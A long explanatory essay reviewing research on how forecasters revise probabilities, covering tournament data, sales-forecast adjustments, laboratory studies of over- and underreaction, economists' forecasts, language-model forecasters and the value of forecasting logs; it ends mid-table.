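Forecasters who revised often started out no more accurate than others but later outperformed them. They logged in more often, clicked on more news links, and scored higher on political knowledge and open-mindedness. Those who revised in small steps weren't more active in these ways, but they did better on tests of abstract reasoning. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that how often people revise reflects how much information they take in, while how far they revise reflects how well they process it.

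Frequent revisers are more accurate partly because of timing. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) show in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasts become steadily more accurate as a question nears its resolution, so someone who forecast recently has an advantage over someone whose last forecast is two months old. In the Good Judgment data, forecasts at the end of a question were about 0.73 standard deviations better than those at the start. After allowing for timing and for how many forecasts the person had already made, frequent revisers still led by about 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.08 after also allowing for the size of their revisions. So they had some extra skill, but much of the benefit of revising often probably comes from replacing old forecasts.

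### What happens when everyone moves less

Atanasov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the link between small revisions and accuracy means forecasters should make smaller revisions. They kept each person's first forecast, shrank or enlarged every later revision by up to 30%, and limited the results to between 0% and 100%. They then scored the last forecast in each altered series.

The imaginary forecaster on the Assad question went from 25% to 45% to 9%. Shrinking both moves by 30% gives 25%, 39% and 13.8%, while enlarging them by 30% gives 25%, 51% and 4.2%. Assad stayed in power, so in this case the enlarged moves would have given the best final score.

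Across the tournament, making everyone's revisions 20–30% larger also improved the Brier score by 0.3% on average, while making them smaller worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions, 25% with smaller ones, and 10% with no change. Even people who made small revisions would have improved by about 0.7% with larger ones. Their revisions were small because their first forecasts were good, and even smaller revisions would have left those forecasts out of date.

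The possible gain from resizing revisions is tiny compared with the differences between forecasters. In this analysis, small-step forecasters did better on their last forecasts, with an average score of 0.22 against 0.29 for large-step forecasters. An organiser who wants better forecasts should therefore look for people who tend to make small revisions, and let them decide how much to revise.

Frequent, small revisions are easy to imitate, but imitating them can worsen a forecaster's score. In the earlier 100-day example, going straight from 25% to 9% on day 51 gave an average score of 0.071. Suppose a forecaster who already believes 9% on day 51 instead moves to 21% that day, 17% on day 61, 13% on day 71 and 9% on day 81. Their update frequency rises from 2 to 5 and their update magnitude falls from 16 points to 4, which makes them look like a superforecaster, but their score worsens to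 0.084. Their forecasts are also incoherent, because they know in advance which way the next revision will go.

### Moving too little and too much at once

The simulation suggests slight underreaction, but when Atanasov and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's movement test to the same people, they found too much movement. The excess averaged 0.074 for people who made large revisions and 0.006, barely distinguishable from zero, for people who made small ones. It was also higher for people who revised infrequently (0.044) than for those who revised often (0.024).

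The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. The simulation scores only the last forecast. It scales all of a person's moves by the same factor, so reversals along the way cancel out, and it in effect tests whether the last forecast should have been further from the first. The movement test adds up every step, including the final jump from the last forecast to the outcome. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, point out that two people who make identical revisions can therefore get different volatility scores, and that the person whose last forecast was less accurate gets the higher score.

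Suppose someone gives 80% to events that happen 60% of the time, then lowers the forecast to 70%. The revision adds 0.01 to the movement and the jump to the outcome adds 0.25 on average, for a total of 0.26. A coherent stream that starts at 80% should average 0.16, so this one moves too much. Yet the revision was too small. A revision 30% larger would have brought the forecast to 67% and improved the expected Brier score from 0.50 to 0.49.

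Forecasters can also produce excess movement by zigzagging, but people who revise about once per question can rarely do that. Overconfident first forecasts seem a likelier explanation for most of this sample, which is consistent with the higher excess among people who seldom revised. Advising these people to react less to news would make their forecasts worse, because they need better first forecasts or more willingness to abandon bad ones.

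### What training changed

The comparisons so far are between people who chose their own habits, but the tournament also included an experiment. At the start of each season, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to a training course of about an hour. It taught them to work out base rates from comparable past cases, combine conflicting sources, and revise forecasts in response to new information. Training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% in each season.

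Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters made revisions about 12% smaller than untrained forecasters did, although their training included no general advice to revise in small steps. The trained forecasters also revised about 15% more often, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.075).

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of training came from changes in revision habits. Smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the improvement in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. More frequent revisions accounted for 17%, but the interval ran from −2% to 35%, so the true share could be zero. Confirmations accounted for less than 1%.

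In Scientific American, the researchers concluded that people can learn techniques for updating their beliefs. The experiment supports the claim that training makes people more accurate and changes how they revise. It doesn't establish that the smaller revisions caused the better scores, because nobody randomly assigned the size of revisions. A lesson on base rates could improve a person's first forecast, which would both raise their score and leave them less to correct. In the mediation analysis, that improvement would look like an effect of the smaller revisions. The evidence on first and last forecasts makes this explanation quite likely.

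A training programme based on these results should therefore teach people how to make a first forecast. Smaller revisions will probably follow, and if they don't, there is no reason to ask forecasters for them.

### Revision habits as a sign of skill

Mellers, Stone and colleagues had already found some of this pattern in the tournament's first two years (*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015). They studied 743 people who had each made at least 30 predictions on a total of 199 questions. People who made more predictions per question had less error, and this correlation (−0.49) was the strongest for any trait or behaviour measured. Time spent thinking before a forecast and working in a team each correlated −0.30 with error, and the most predictive intelligence test correlated −0.23. The number of questions a person attempted was not significantly related to accuracy.

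Mellers and colleagues also compared groups of predictors and found that forecasters' behaviour during the tournament predicted accuracy better than personal traits measured beforehand. The two behaviours, update frequency and thinking time, had a multiple correlation with accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.31 for personal traits and 0.34 for working conditions (training and teamwork). All the predictors combined had a multiple correlation of 0.64.

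They too found that update frequency had no effect on the accuracy of first forecasts and a stronger than usual effect on that of last ones. This is only partly independent confirmation of the later study, because both used data from the same tournament. The later study found a weaker correlation for frequency, −0.32, in a sample that covered more seasons and left out people who worked in teams.

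Atanasov and Himmelstein later gathered 89 correlations between forecasting error and its possible predictors, from 16 manuscripts. The median was 0.23, ignoring sign. A selection shows where revision habits stand:

| Predictor | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Brier score on other questions | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Average size of revisions on other questions | 0.45 |
| Distance from the crowd's forecasts on other questions | 0.44 |
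| Forecasts per question on other questions | −0.32 |
| Visual pattern-recognition test | −0.23 |
| Tests of political knowledge | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Level of education | −0.03 to −0.13 |

The studies used different people, questions and scoring methods, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the size of someone's revisions predicted their accuracy much better than their education or knowledge of politics did, and about as well as some measures of past accuracy. Distance from the crowd's forecast can also be measured before outcomes are known, but it works as a predictor only if the crowd isn't badly biased.

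Atanasov and Himmelstein caution that these correlations do not show what causes accuracy. They consider the findings mainly useful to organisers who select or weight forecasters, and less useful to forecasters who want to improve.

Himmelstein and colleagues used two seasons of a later tournament, run by the same US research agency, to study how the best way to identify good forecasters changes over time. Intelligence tests and similar measures helped when forecasters had little or no track record, but past accuracy became the better predictor as questions resolved. Short tournaments reach that point quickly. Mellers and colleagues selected the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart in accuracy for the rest of the two years. Programmes that ask about AI in 2050 may have to rely on tests and similar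 measures for much longer, unless they also ask the same people questions that resolve soon.

### Why small adjustments hurt sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 product sales forecasts from four companies. Software produced a statistical forecast for each product, which the company's planners could then change. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often reduced it.

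Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the difference to the planners' reasons for adjusting. Senior managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have reliable information, perhaps about a coming promotion. Many small adjustments were hedges against unreliable information, or were made to show that the planner was doing something. The food company's planners changed 91% of the software's forecasts. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the rest once they are tired.

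Figures in an earlier working paper from the same project fit this account. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) counted how often planners at the three manufacturers moved a forecast in the right direction. Small upward adjustments were right 55% of the time, little better than chance, while large ones were right 74% of the time. Downward adjustments were right 63% of the time when small and 79% when large.

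Planners also tended to be too optimistic, and this bias grew with the size of the adjustment. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that human judgement reduced the manufacturers' average percentage error by 3.6 points, but would have reduced it by more than 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments. Large changes were worth making when planners had solid information, but a large change didn't always mean that they had it.

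Atanasov and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with their own results. People in the tournament were revising their own forecasts, and may have judged how far to trust them better than planners judge a computer's output. The tournament also ranked people purely on accuracy, while planners had reason to look busy. What Fildes and Goodwin saw in the companies seems to support the second explanation well. The first is reasonable, but neither study tested it.

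A simpler explanation is that the two studies made different comparisons. Fildes and colleagues asked which changes improved the original forecast, while Atanasov and colleagues asked which people were most accurate. People who begin with poor forecasts make large revisions, which can help them a lot but still leave them less accurate than people who began with good ones. The tournament data show this pattern, since the disadvantage of large-step forecasters was much smaller on their last forecasts than on their first. The two studies' results therefore conflict little. In both settings, large revisions made sense when there was a good reason for them, and small ones were worth making only if they reflected real information.

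### How far this carries over to AI

On a question of the median length, 81 days, the person with 2.8 forecasts per question revised about every six weeks, and a typical superforecaster about every three weeks. The data support checking a forecast more than once in three months. They can't show whether a ten-year forecast about AI benefits from a revision every few weeks or from one after each important piece of news. They also provide little evidence about forecasts revised weekly, like those of the AI models on the AIRO dashboard. The weaker result for superforecasters suggests that the benefit of extra revisions shrinks well before revisions become weekly.

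Many of the questions also involved events that developed gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in sport and clinical drug trials. AI probably falls in between. Company revenue and computing capacity mostly grow gradually, but a new model can change a benchmark record overnight, and a forecaster who insists on small revisions would then be slow to respond.

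In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held, as when a leader was still in office at the deadline. Forecasters gain on such questions by lowering the probability slightly every few weeks as time runs out. On the other questions, where the status quo changed or timing was irrelevant, the coefficient for magnitude fell from 0.087 to 0.028 and was not statistically significant, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. The coefficient for frequency changed less, from −0.053 to −0.045. If AI milestones keep arriving before their deadlines, the size of revisions may be a poor guide to who is forecasting well.

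Nearly every revision to a 2% forecast of catastrophe is small in percentage points, so that measure hardly distinguishes steady forecasters from erratic ones. Log odds would distinguish them, but nobody has shown that forecasters who make small revisions in log odds at such low probabilities are more accurate.

The most serious limit is that small revisions were a good sign because tournament questions resolved quickly. Most resolved within about three months, and by then good forecasts had moved most of the way towards 0% or 100%. A person who got there through small revisions must have started close to the right answer. Forecasts about AI in 2050 have barely begun to move towards either end. Someone whose forecast has hardly changed since 2023 may have had a good first forecast or may have stopped paying attention, and we can't tell which from the size of their revisions.

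## When people react too little and when too much

In a forecasting tournament, nobody knows exactly how far a piece of news should have moved a forecast. In laboratory experiments, researchers create the evidence themselves, so they can calculate the correct revision and compare it with what people do. They have found that people tend to underreact to strong evidence and large samples, and to overreact to weak evidence and small, striking samples.

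### Conservatism

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards studied belief revision with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other one. The four blue chips cancel four of the reds, which leaves four reds to count:

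odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%

Most people answer between 70% and 80%. One red chip would justify 70%, and about 1.6 would justify 80%, so people treat four chips' worth of evidence as if it were one or two.

Psychologists call underreaction to new evidence *conservatism*. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. He thought this was mainly because people had trouble combining pieces of evidence, even when they understood what each one meant.

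Phillips and Edwards found in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966) that people were less conservative when each chip was less informative. Neither the starting probabilities nor the number of chips affected how conservative they were.

### Strength and weight

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) asked people about a coin biased to land on one side 60% of the time when spun. Participants learned how many spins came up heads and judged whether the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds that it does by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between heads and tails matters. Three heads in 3 spins and 10 heads in 17 spins both give three more heads than tails, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 77% in either case.

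People were too confident after three heads out of three and not confident enough after ten out of 17. Griffin and Tversky called the proportion of heads the *strength* of the evidence and the number of spins its *weight*. They argued that people form an impression from the strength and then adjust it too little for the weight. Their account predicts underreaction in Edwards's example because the sample was fairly large and the majority of red chips was modest.

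Combining evidence seems to be especially hard for rare events. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, found that people don't recognise that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose an event has a 1% probability, and a warning sign would raise that to 10%. The sign multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. A second, equally strong and independent sign would multiply them by 11 again, to 11:9, or 55%. Someone who adds nine points for each sign would get only 19%. This matters for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which mostly start at a few percent or less. However, two warnings about AI are seldom fully independent.

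### When the situation can change

The bags and coins in these experiments stayed the same. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied how people detect a change in the process that produces the evidence. In the basic task, people watch a series of red and blue balls and estimate the probability that the source has switched from a mostly red bin to a mostly blue one. They know how likely a switch is and what each bin contains.

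Suppose the first ball is blue. A noisy source gives blue balls 40% of the time before the switch and 60% after it, while a precise source gives them 10% of the time before and 90% after. The table below shows the correct probabilities that the switch has already happened.

| Chance of a switch before the first ball | Noisy source | Precise source |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (stable) | 3% | 16% |
| 20% (unstable) | 27% | 69% |

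The right answer after seeing the same blue ball can therefore be anywhere from 3% to 69%. A person who looks mainly at the ball and always answers 30% will overreact tenfold in the stable, noisy setting and underreact badly in the unstable, precise one. They will by luck be about right in the unstable, noisy setting.

Massey and Wu ran three experiments, two in which people estimated probabilities and one in which they made predictions. People overreacted most often in stable environments with noisy signals and underreacted most often in unstable environments with precise signals. Massey and Wu attribute this to *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and only secondarily to the system that produced it.

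Outside the laboratory, nobody tells forecasters how likely a change is, or even that one is possible. In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) tested how much this information matters. Participants watched 2,000 draws from a box of red and blue rings and kept estimating the share of blue ones, which rose and fell in a smooth wave. In the first experiment, the researchers didn't mention that the share could change. When the share completed a cycle every 200 draws, people's estimates were off by 33 percentage points on average. In an earlier study with the same wave, participants knew that the share could change, and their estimates were off by an average of 16 points.

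A second experiment also varied how much effort it took to enter a new estimate. People tracked the share accurately and in occasional steps, as in the earlier studies, only when they knew it could change and revising took effort. When forecasts rarely change, part of the reason may therefore be that the website makes them hard to update. Organisers can at least make revising easy and tell forecasters that a trend may break.

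### Weak and strong signals

Experiments with chips and cards led researchers to see conservatism, or reacting too little to evidence, as the normal human error. But most of these experiments used quite informative signals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that in every experiment in a review of 21 such papers, a single chip or card pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time.

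They filled the gap with an experiment on 500 people. A computer chose one of two decks with equal probability and showed participants a card from it, and they estimated how likely it was that the card came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, the researchers varied the correct answer from barely above 50% to about 95%. People treated very weak cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as informative. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the correct answer was about 64%. Edwards's chips, at 70%, were in the range where people underreact.

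Measured in log odds, the results fit a simple formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Converted back into probabilities, the formula gives these answers:

| Correct answer | Fitted answer | Weight on the card (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

Each overreaction here is only about one percentage point, but these errors can add up because weak news arrives far more often than strong news. If ten 51% cards in a row favoured the same deck, the correct answer would be 60%, but a person who overreacted to each card would reach 68%. If the cards pointed both ways, that person's forecast would swing back and forth even though they had learned almost nothing.

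Augenblick and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength. They therefore sensibly shade their estimates of its strength towards a moderate value, which makes weak signals seem stronger and strong ones weaker. Consistent with this, people with more practice at the task, or better scores on a short reasoning test, were closer to correct on both weak and strong signals. The theory doesn't apply when people ignore weak news altogether or can't tell which way it points.

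The researchers also showed participants three cards at once. People reacted less to these than to a single card carrying the same total evidence, as Griffin and Tversky would predict. A forecaster might therefore react too much to ten small news items read one at a time, but too little to a report summarising all ten. The experiment didn't test that comparison directly.

People also bought too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. In the working paper by Augenblick and colleagues, participants could buy one card for $0.50, two for $1.50 or three for $3. When a card would point to the right deck only 55% of the time, it wasn't worth the price, but most people bought at least one. When cards were right 73% of the time, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% of people bought fewer.

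Card decks are artificial, so the researchers repeated the test with 500 basketball fans. For a given point in a game, each fan learned a team's chance of winning, saw whether the next shot went in, and gave a new probability. A basket near the end of a game is much stronger evidence of who will win than one near the start. The fans understood this but adjusted for it too little. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight implied by a statistical model of past games, and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the weight it implied.

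Augenblick and colleagues also studied markets with real money at stake, using betting on about 260,000 sports events and options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so they used the movement test. Betting prices moved too much early in games and too little near the end, as Augenblick and Rabin had already found in the same data. The probabilities implied by option prices moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry, even though the news in those months revealed very little about the final value. After that, they moved too little or about the right amount.

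The market evidence is less direct than the experiments. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and prices can also move too much because people neglect what they already knew. Still, the same pattern appears in card games, basketball and financial markets, which is strong evidence that distance from the outcome matters. When the outcome is far away, most news is weak, and people probably overreact to it.

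### Judging a cause and forecasting a number

The wording of the question can also reverse the error. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) showed people one month's share-price growth for an imaginary firm. Good firms averaged growth of 100 and bad firms averaged 0, with random variation around both. In some questions, people estimated the percentage chance that the firm was good, and in others, its expected growth the next month.

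The two correct answers are the same number. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the firm is good should expect growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. But the same people erred in different directions:

| Question | Underreacted | Overreacted |
|---|---|---|
| Is the firm good? | 61% of answers | 24% |
| How much will it grow next month? | 40% | 54% |

When people judged the firm's type, they left their starting probability unchanged in 30% of answers. When they forecast growth, 20% of answers were exactly 100 or 0, as if the person were certain of the type, and another 12% repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Reminding people of their own judgement about the firm while they forecast growth barely helped.

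AI forecasters have to judge causes ("Has progress sped up?") and predict numbers ("What will the best score be in December?"). If the laboratory results carry over to AI forecasting, a panel could be too slow to accept that progress has sped up and also too quick to extrapolate the latest score. Organisers who ask both types of question can check the answers for contradictions.

### Professional economic forecasters

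Economists can study reactions to real news because professionals have been forecasting inflation and growth several times a year for decades, and the outcomes are known. The usual test is a regression of each forecast's error on the revision that produced it:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If forecasters use their information well, their revisions don't predict the errors that follow, so b is zero. A positive b means underreaction. Suppose a is zero and an economist raises an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If b is 0.5, inflation will average 3.5% after revisions like this one, so the economist should have raised the forecast further. If b is −0.5, inflation will average 2.5%, so the economist overreacted and half of the revision was unjustified. The right revision is 1 + b times the actual one.

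Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used a related test that doesn't require knowing the outcome. He checked whether successive revisions to a forecast of the same event tended to go in the same direction, which would violate the martingale property. They often did, and he suggested that forecasters were revealing their changes of mind gradually, perhaps to avoid looking inconsistent.

In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran the error-on-revision regression on average forecasts of US inflation and found a b of about 1.2. The average forecast therefore moved only about 45% (1 ÷ 2.2) as far as it should have.

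Underreaction in the average forecast doesn't show that individual professionals are conservative. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo and colleagues (2020) ran the regression on individual forecasters as well as on the average. For most of the economic series they studied, b was negative for individuals, meaning they tended to overreact, even though it was positive for the average, meaning the consensus underreacted.

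Forecasters can react too little and too much at the same time if they see different news. Suppose two analysts, Ann and Ben, expect a company's revenue to be $100 billion next year. Two independent pieces of news will each raise or lower that revenue by $10 billion, with equal probability. Ann sees only one and Ben sees only the other. Each should move their forecast by $10 billion, but both overreact and move it by $15 billion.

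| Ann's news | Ben's news | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast | Average | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 115 | 115 | 115 | 120 |
| Good | Bad | 115 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Bad | Good | 85 | 115 | 100 | 100 |
| Bad | Bad | 85 | 85 | 85 | 80 |

When Ann forecasts 115, revenue is 120 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 110. Her revision of 15 is followed by an average error of −5, so her b is −1/3. When the average forecast rises to 115, revenue is always 120, so b for the average forecast is +1/3. The average forecast reacts too little because each piece of news reaches only half of the forecasters, and their overreactions aren't large enough to make up for that.

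If Ann and Ben had reacted correctly, their average would have reached only 110 when revenue was 120, so it would have lagged even more. A slow-moving consensus is therefore no evidence that its members are stubborn. Telling Ann and Ben to revise further might improve the average, but it would make their own forecasts worse. If they shared their news and kept reacting as strongly as before, both would forecast 130 after two good reports, and the consensus would move too far as well. If past data show that the average lags, an organiser who wants a better consensus could instead leave the individual forecasts alone and enlarge each change in the average.

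Whether people overreact or underreact also varies between series. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises survey evidence that people overreact more at longer horizons and to series whose changes soon fade, and underreact more at shorter horizons and to persistent series. Evidence from betting and options markets shows the same pattern for horizons.

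The regression has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, random noise in individual forecasts pushes b below zero and looks like overreaction, because a forecast mistakenly entered too high raises the revision and lowers the error that follows. Averaging forecasts removes much of this noise. Second, fully informed, rational forecasters can still make predictable errors when the trend may change. For example, a forecaster who rightly sees a 10% yearly chance of a slump will usually forecast too low in a decade without one. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (2024), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, deals with this kind of problem. The short history of AI forecasting probably contains too few changes of trend to rule out this source of error.

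### Language models as forecasters

Language models' revisions are easy to test because a model can forecast the same question many times. On He and colleagues' *Martingale Score* test, models usually became more entrenched in their first view as they reasoned further. Asking a model to think for longer may therefore be a poor way to get a second opinion.

This test measures what happens when a model reasons more, not when it reads new evidence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) comes closer to testing how models respond to evidence. It checks whether a model's probabilities for related events fit together. One check was whether a forecast equals the weighted average of the forecasts the model would make if some other event did or didn't happen. More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores.

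A model can pass such checks and still give a news story too much weight. A researcher could test for this by giving the model evidence of known strength, like the cards in the experiments, and seeing whether its revisions grow in proportion to that strength. The regression that economists use would also work on short-run questions. For a dashboard that asks models for new forecasts every week, it would help to first run each model several times on the same evidence, because random differences between runs look like revisions.

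### What AI forecasters face

METR's time horizons have wide margins of error, and a new training method could speed up AI progress at any time. In Massey and Wu's terms, the signals are noisy, which favours overreaction, and the environment may be unstable, which favours underreaction. Their participants knew how likely a change was, but AI forecasters have to estimate this and may reasonably disagree about it.

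General advice to revise more or to revise less is therefore risky. Atanasov and colleagues worry that US intelligence training, which stresses the danger of underreaction, may encourage overreaction. In their own tournament, people's forecasts moved too much overall, yet slightly larger revisions would have improved their final forecasts.

People forecasting AI will most likely overreact to individual results and underreact to the combined evidence. A single benchmark result is usually weak evidence for a forecast about 2040 because the outcome is so far away, and the studies of cards, basketball and markets all suggest that people overreact to weak evidence. But several modest results in the same direction can together be strong evidence, which people tend to underrate.

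Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress has permanently sped up. A new model then scores above the old trend, a result that is twice as likely if progress has sped up as if it hasn't. The odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, so the probability should rise to 18%. A forecaster who jumps to 50% has overreacted. After three such independent results, the odds are 8:9 and the probability should be 47%. A forecaster who dismissed each result as noise and stayed at 10% is now further off than the one who jumped to 50% after the first result, even though no single result justified a large revision.

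## Writing down revisions and the reasons for them

A forecaster who goes from 10% to 47% over three benchmark results can record the numbers, record the numbers with a reason for each change, or rely on memory. People who recommend a forecasting log usually claim that it lets someone score the forecasts, that it corrects the forecaster's memory, and that writing down reasons improves the next forecast. The claim about scoring hardly needs evidence, and good experiments support the one about memory. Writing down reasons takes the most work, and its benefit to the writer has the weakest support.

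### What scoring needs

To score a forecast, someone needs the probability, the date and the exact wording of the question, and to score a stream of forecasts they need all three for every revision. In the Assad example, someone with a record of only the final 9% couldn't tell whether the forecaster got there on day 71 or waited until day 91.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, recalls in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that people could readily explain afterwards what almost nobody had predicted. This led him to start collecting experts' forecasts, beginning with those of specialists on the Soviet Union.

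Written records matter most when a forecast takes a long time to resolve. *Long range subjective probability* (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving geopolitical conditions, and the last of the questions could not be resolved until 2022. Forecasts about AI in 2050 involve a similar wait, and few people would remember after 25 years what number they had given.

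Public forecasters may also need to prove that they didn't edit their record later. Foresight (2026), a forecasting magazine, describes a method called Seal and Score, which stores a digital fingerprint of each forecast in the Bitcoin blockchain. This proves that the forecast existed by a certain date, but someone could still seal forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% and later reveal only the one that did best. A public log of every entry is a simpler way to solve that problem.

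### How people remember their forecasts

*Hindsight bias* is people's tendency, after learning an outcome, to think they had expected it more than they did. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested whether this bias distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, students in Israel gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

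About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed hadn't happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, a result that could easily be due to chance. The upward error was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

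Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical recollection at each original probability. The lines give these values:

| Original forecast | Recollection if the student believed it happened | Recollection if the student believed it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 26% |
| 60% | 76% | 45% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

The 58% and 64% figures are probably rough, because few unlikely events happened and few likely ones failed to happen. The probabilities people remembered giving also moved slightly towards the middle whatever the outcome, so the difference between the two right-hand columns is a better measure of the bias than either column alone.

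The students' original forecasts left more room for surprise than they remembered. As far as they knew, 10% of the events they had given no chance happened, but almost none of the events they remembered putting below 30% did. Fischhoff and Beyth explain how this could harm later forecasts. Someone who gave an event 30% and remembers 50% may decide to prepare better for events that are 50% likely, and will be unprepared again when the next 30% event happens.

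Making a forecast did little to protect the students from hindsight bias. Among other students, who had made no forecast and estimated what they would have said, about two-thirds guessed too high a probability for events they believed had happened. The students who had made forecasts couldn't look them up, as they could have with a log.

Professionals make the same mistake. In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, Collins writes that many experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. Tetlock's "foxes", who draw on many ideas, did this less than his "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) cites research on the bias in managers' choices, auditing, business start-ups, sport and public policy.

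This is a strong reason to write each probability down. The evidence is less direct for AI forecasts that haven't resolved, because people in these studies were asked about events whose outcomes they thought they knew. But a forecaster impressed by this year's models could easily misremember a 10% forecast from three years ago as 25%. They would then underestimate how much their forecast has changed and how surprised they have been.

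Forecasters can record a number without learning from it. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts defended failed forecasts by arguing that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. It helps to write down beforehand what each result would mean. In his book, Tetlock compared how far surprised experts changed their minds with how far their own earlier odds required, which he could do only because they had committed to those odds in advance. Foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%.

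### Which written reasons go with accuracy

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyse the explanations people wrote with their forecasts in two sets of tournaments. One of the two features they focused on was the use of a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases. On a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last comparable launch had been in 2017, while another did not use one and instead speculated about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention.

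The other feature, *dialectical complexity*, measures how far a writer grapples with considerations that point in different directions. Roughly, it rewards "however" rather than "moreover". Both features went with accuracy:

| Feature of the explanation | Correlation with accuracy, 485 paid online workers | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
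| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These correlations are modest, and weaker than the one between accuracy and the size of people's revisions. Good forecasters also wrote more, and longer explanations scored higher on both features, but in each dataset the two features predicted accuracy better than length did. Tentative words such as "perhaps" had almost no relation to accuracy in the Good Judgment data, so adding them seems to be a poor substitute for thinking about the other side.

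The study can't show that writing such explanations makes anyone more accurate. People who think in terms of past cases will write about them, and would probably forecast just as well without writing anything. The study also used only each person's first explanation on a question, so the results don't cover explanations of revisions.

Forecasters' reports about their own reasoning predicted accuracy less well than the text they wrote. In the fourth season, forecasters could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking it correlated 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's measure, and the two measures correlated 0.29 with each other. A log should therefore record the comparison class itself rather than whether the forecaster used one.

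### Judging forecasters by their process

The closest thing to a randomised test of requiring forecasters to give reasons comes from the Good Judgment Project's fourth season. The project gave 1,850 volunteers the same training and randomly assigned them to three groups. It judged the *outcome accountability* group only on accuracy, the *process accountability* group only on the quality of their forecasting process, and a hybrid group on both equally. The volunteers could answer up to 137 questions over ten months.

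Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, including the number of forecasts per question and links to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the training.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings that led the reader to revise |
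|---|---|---|
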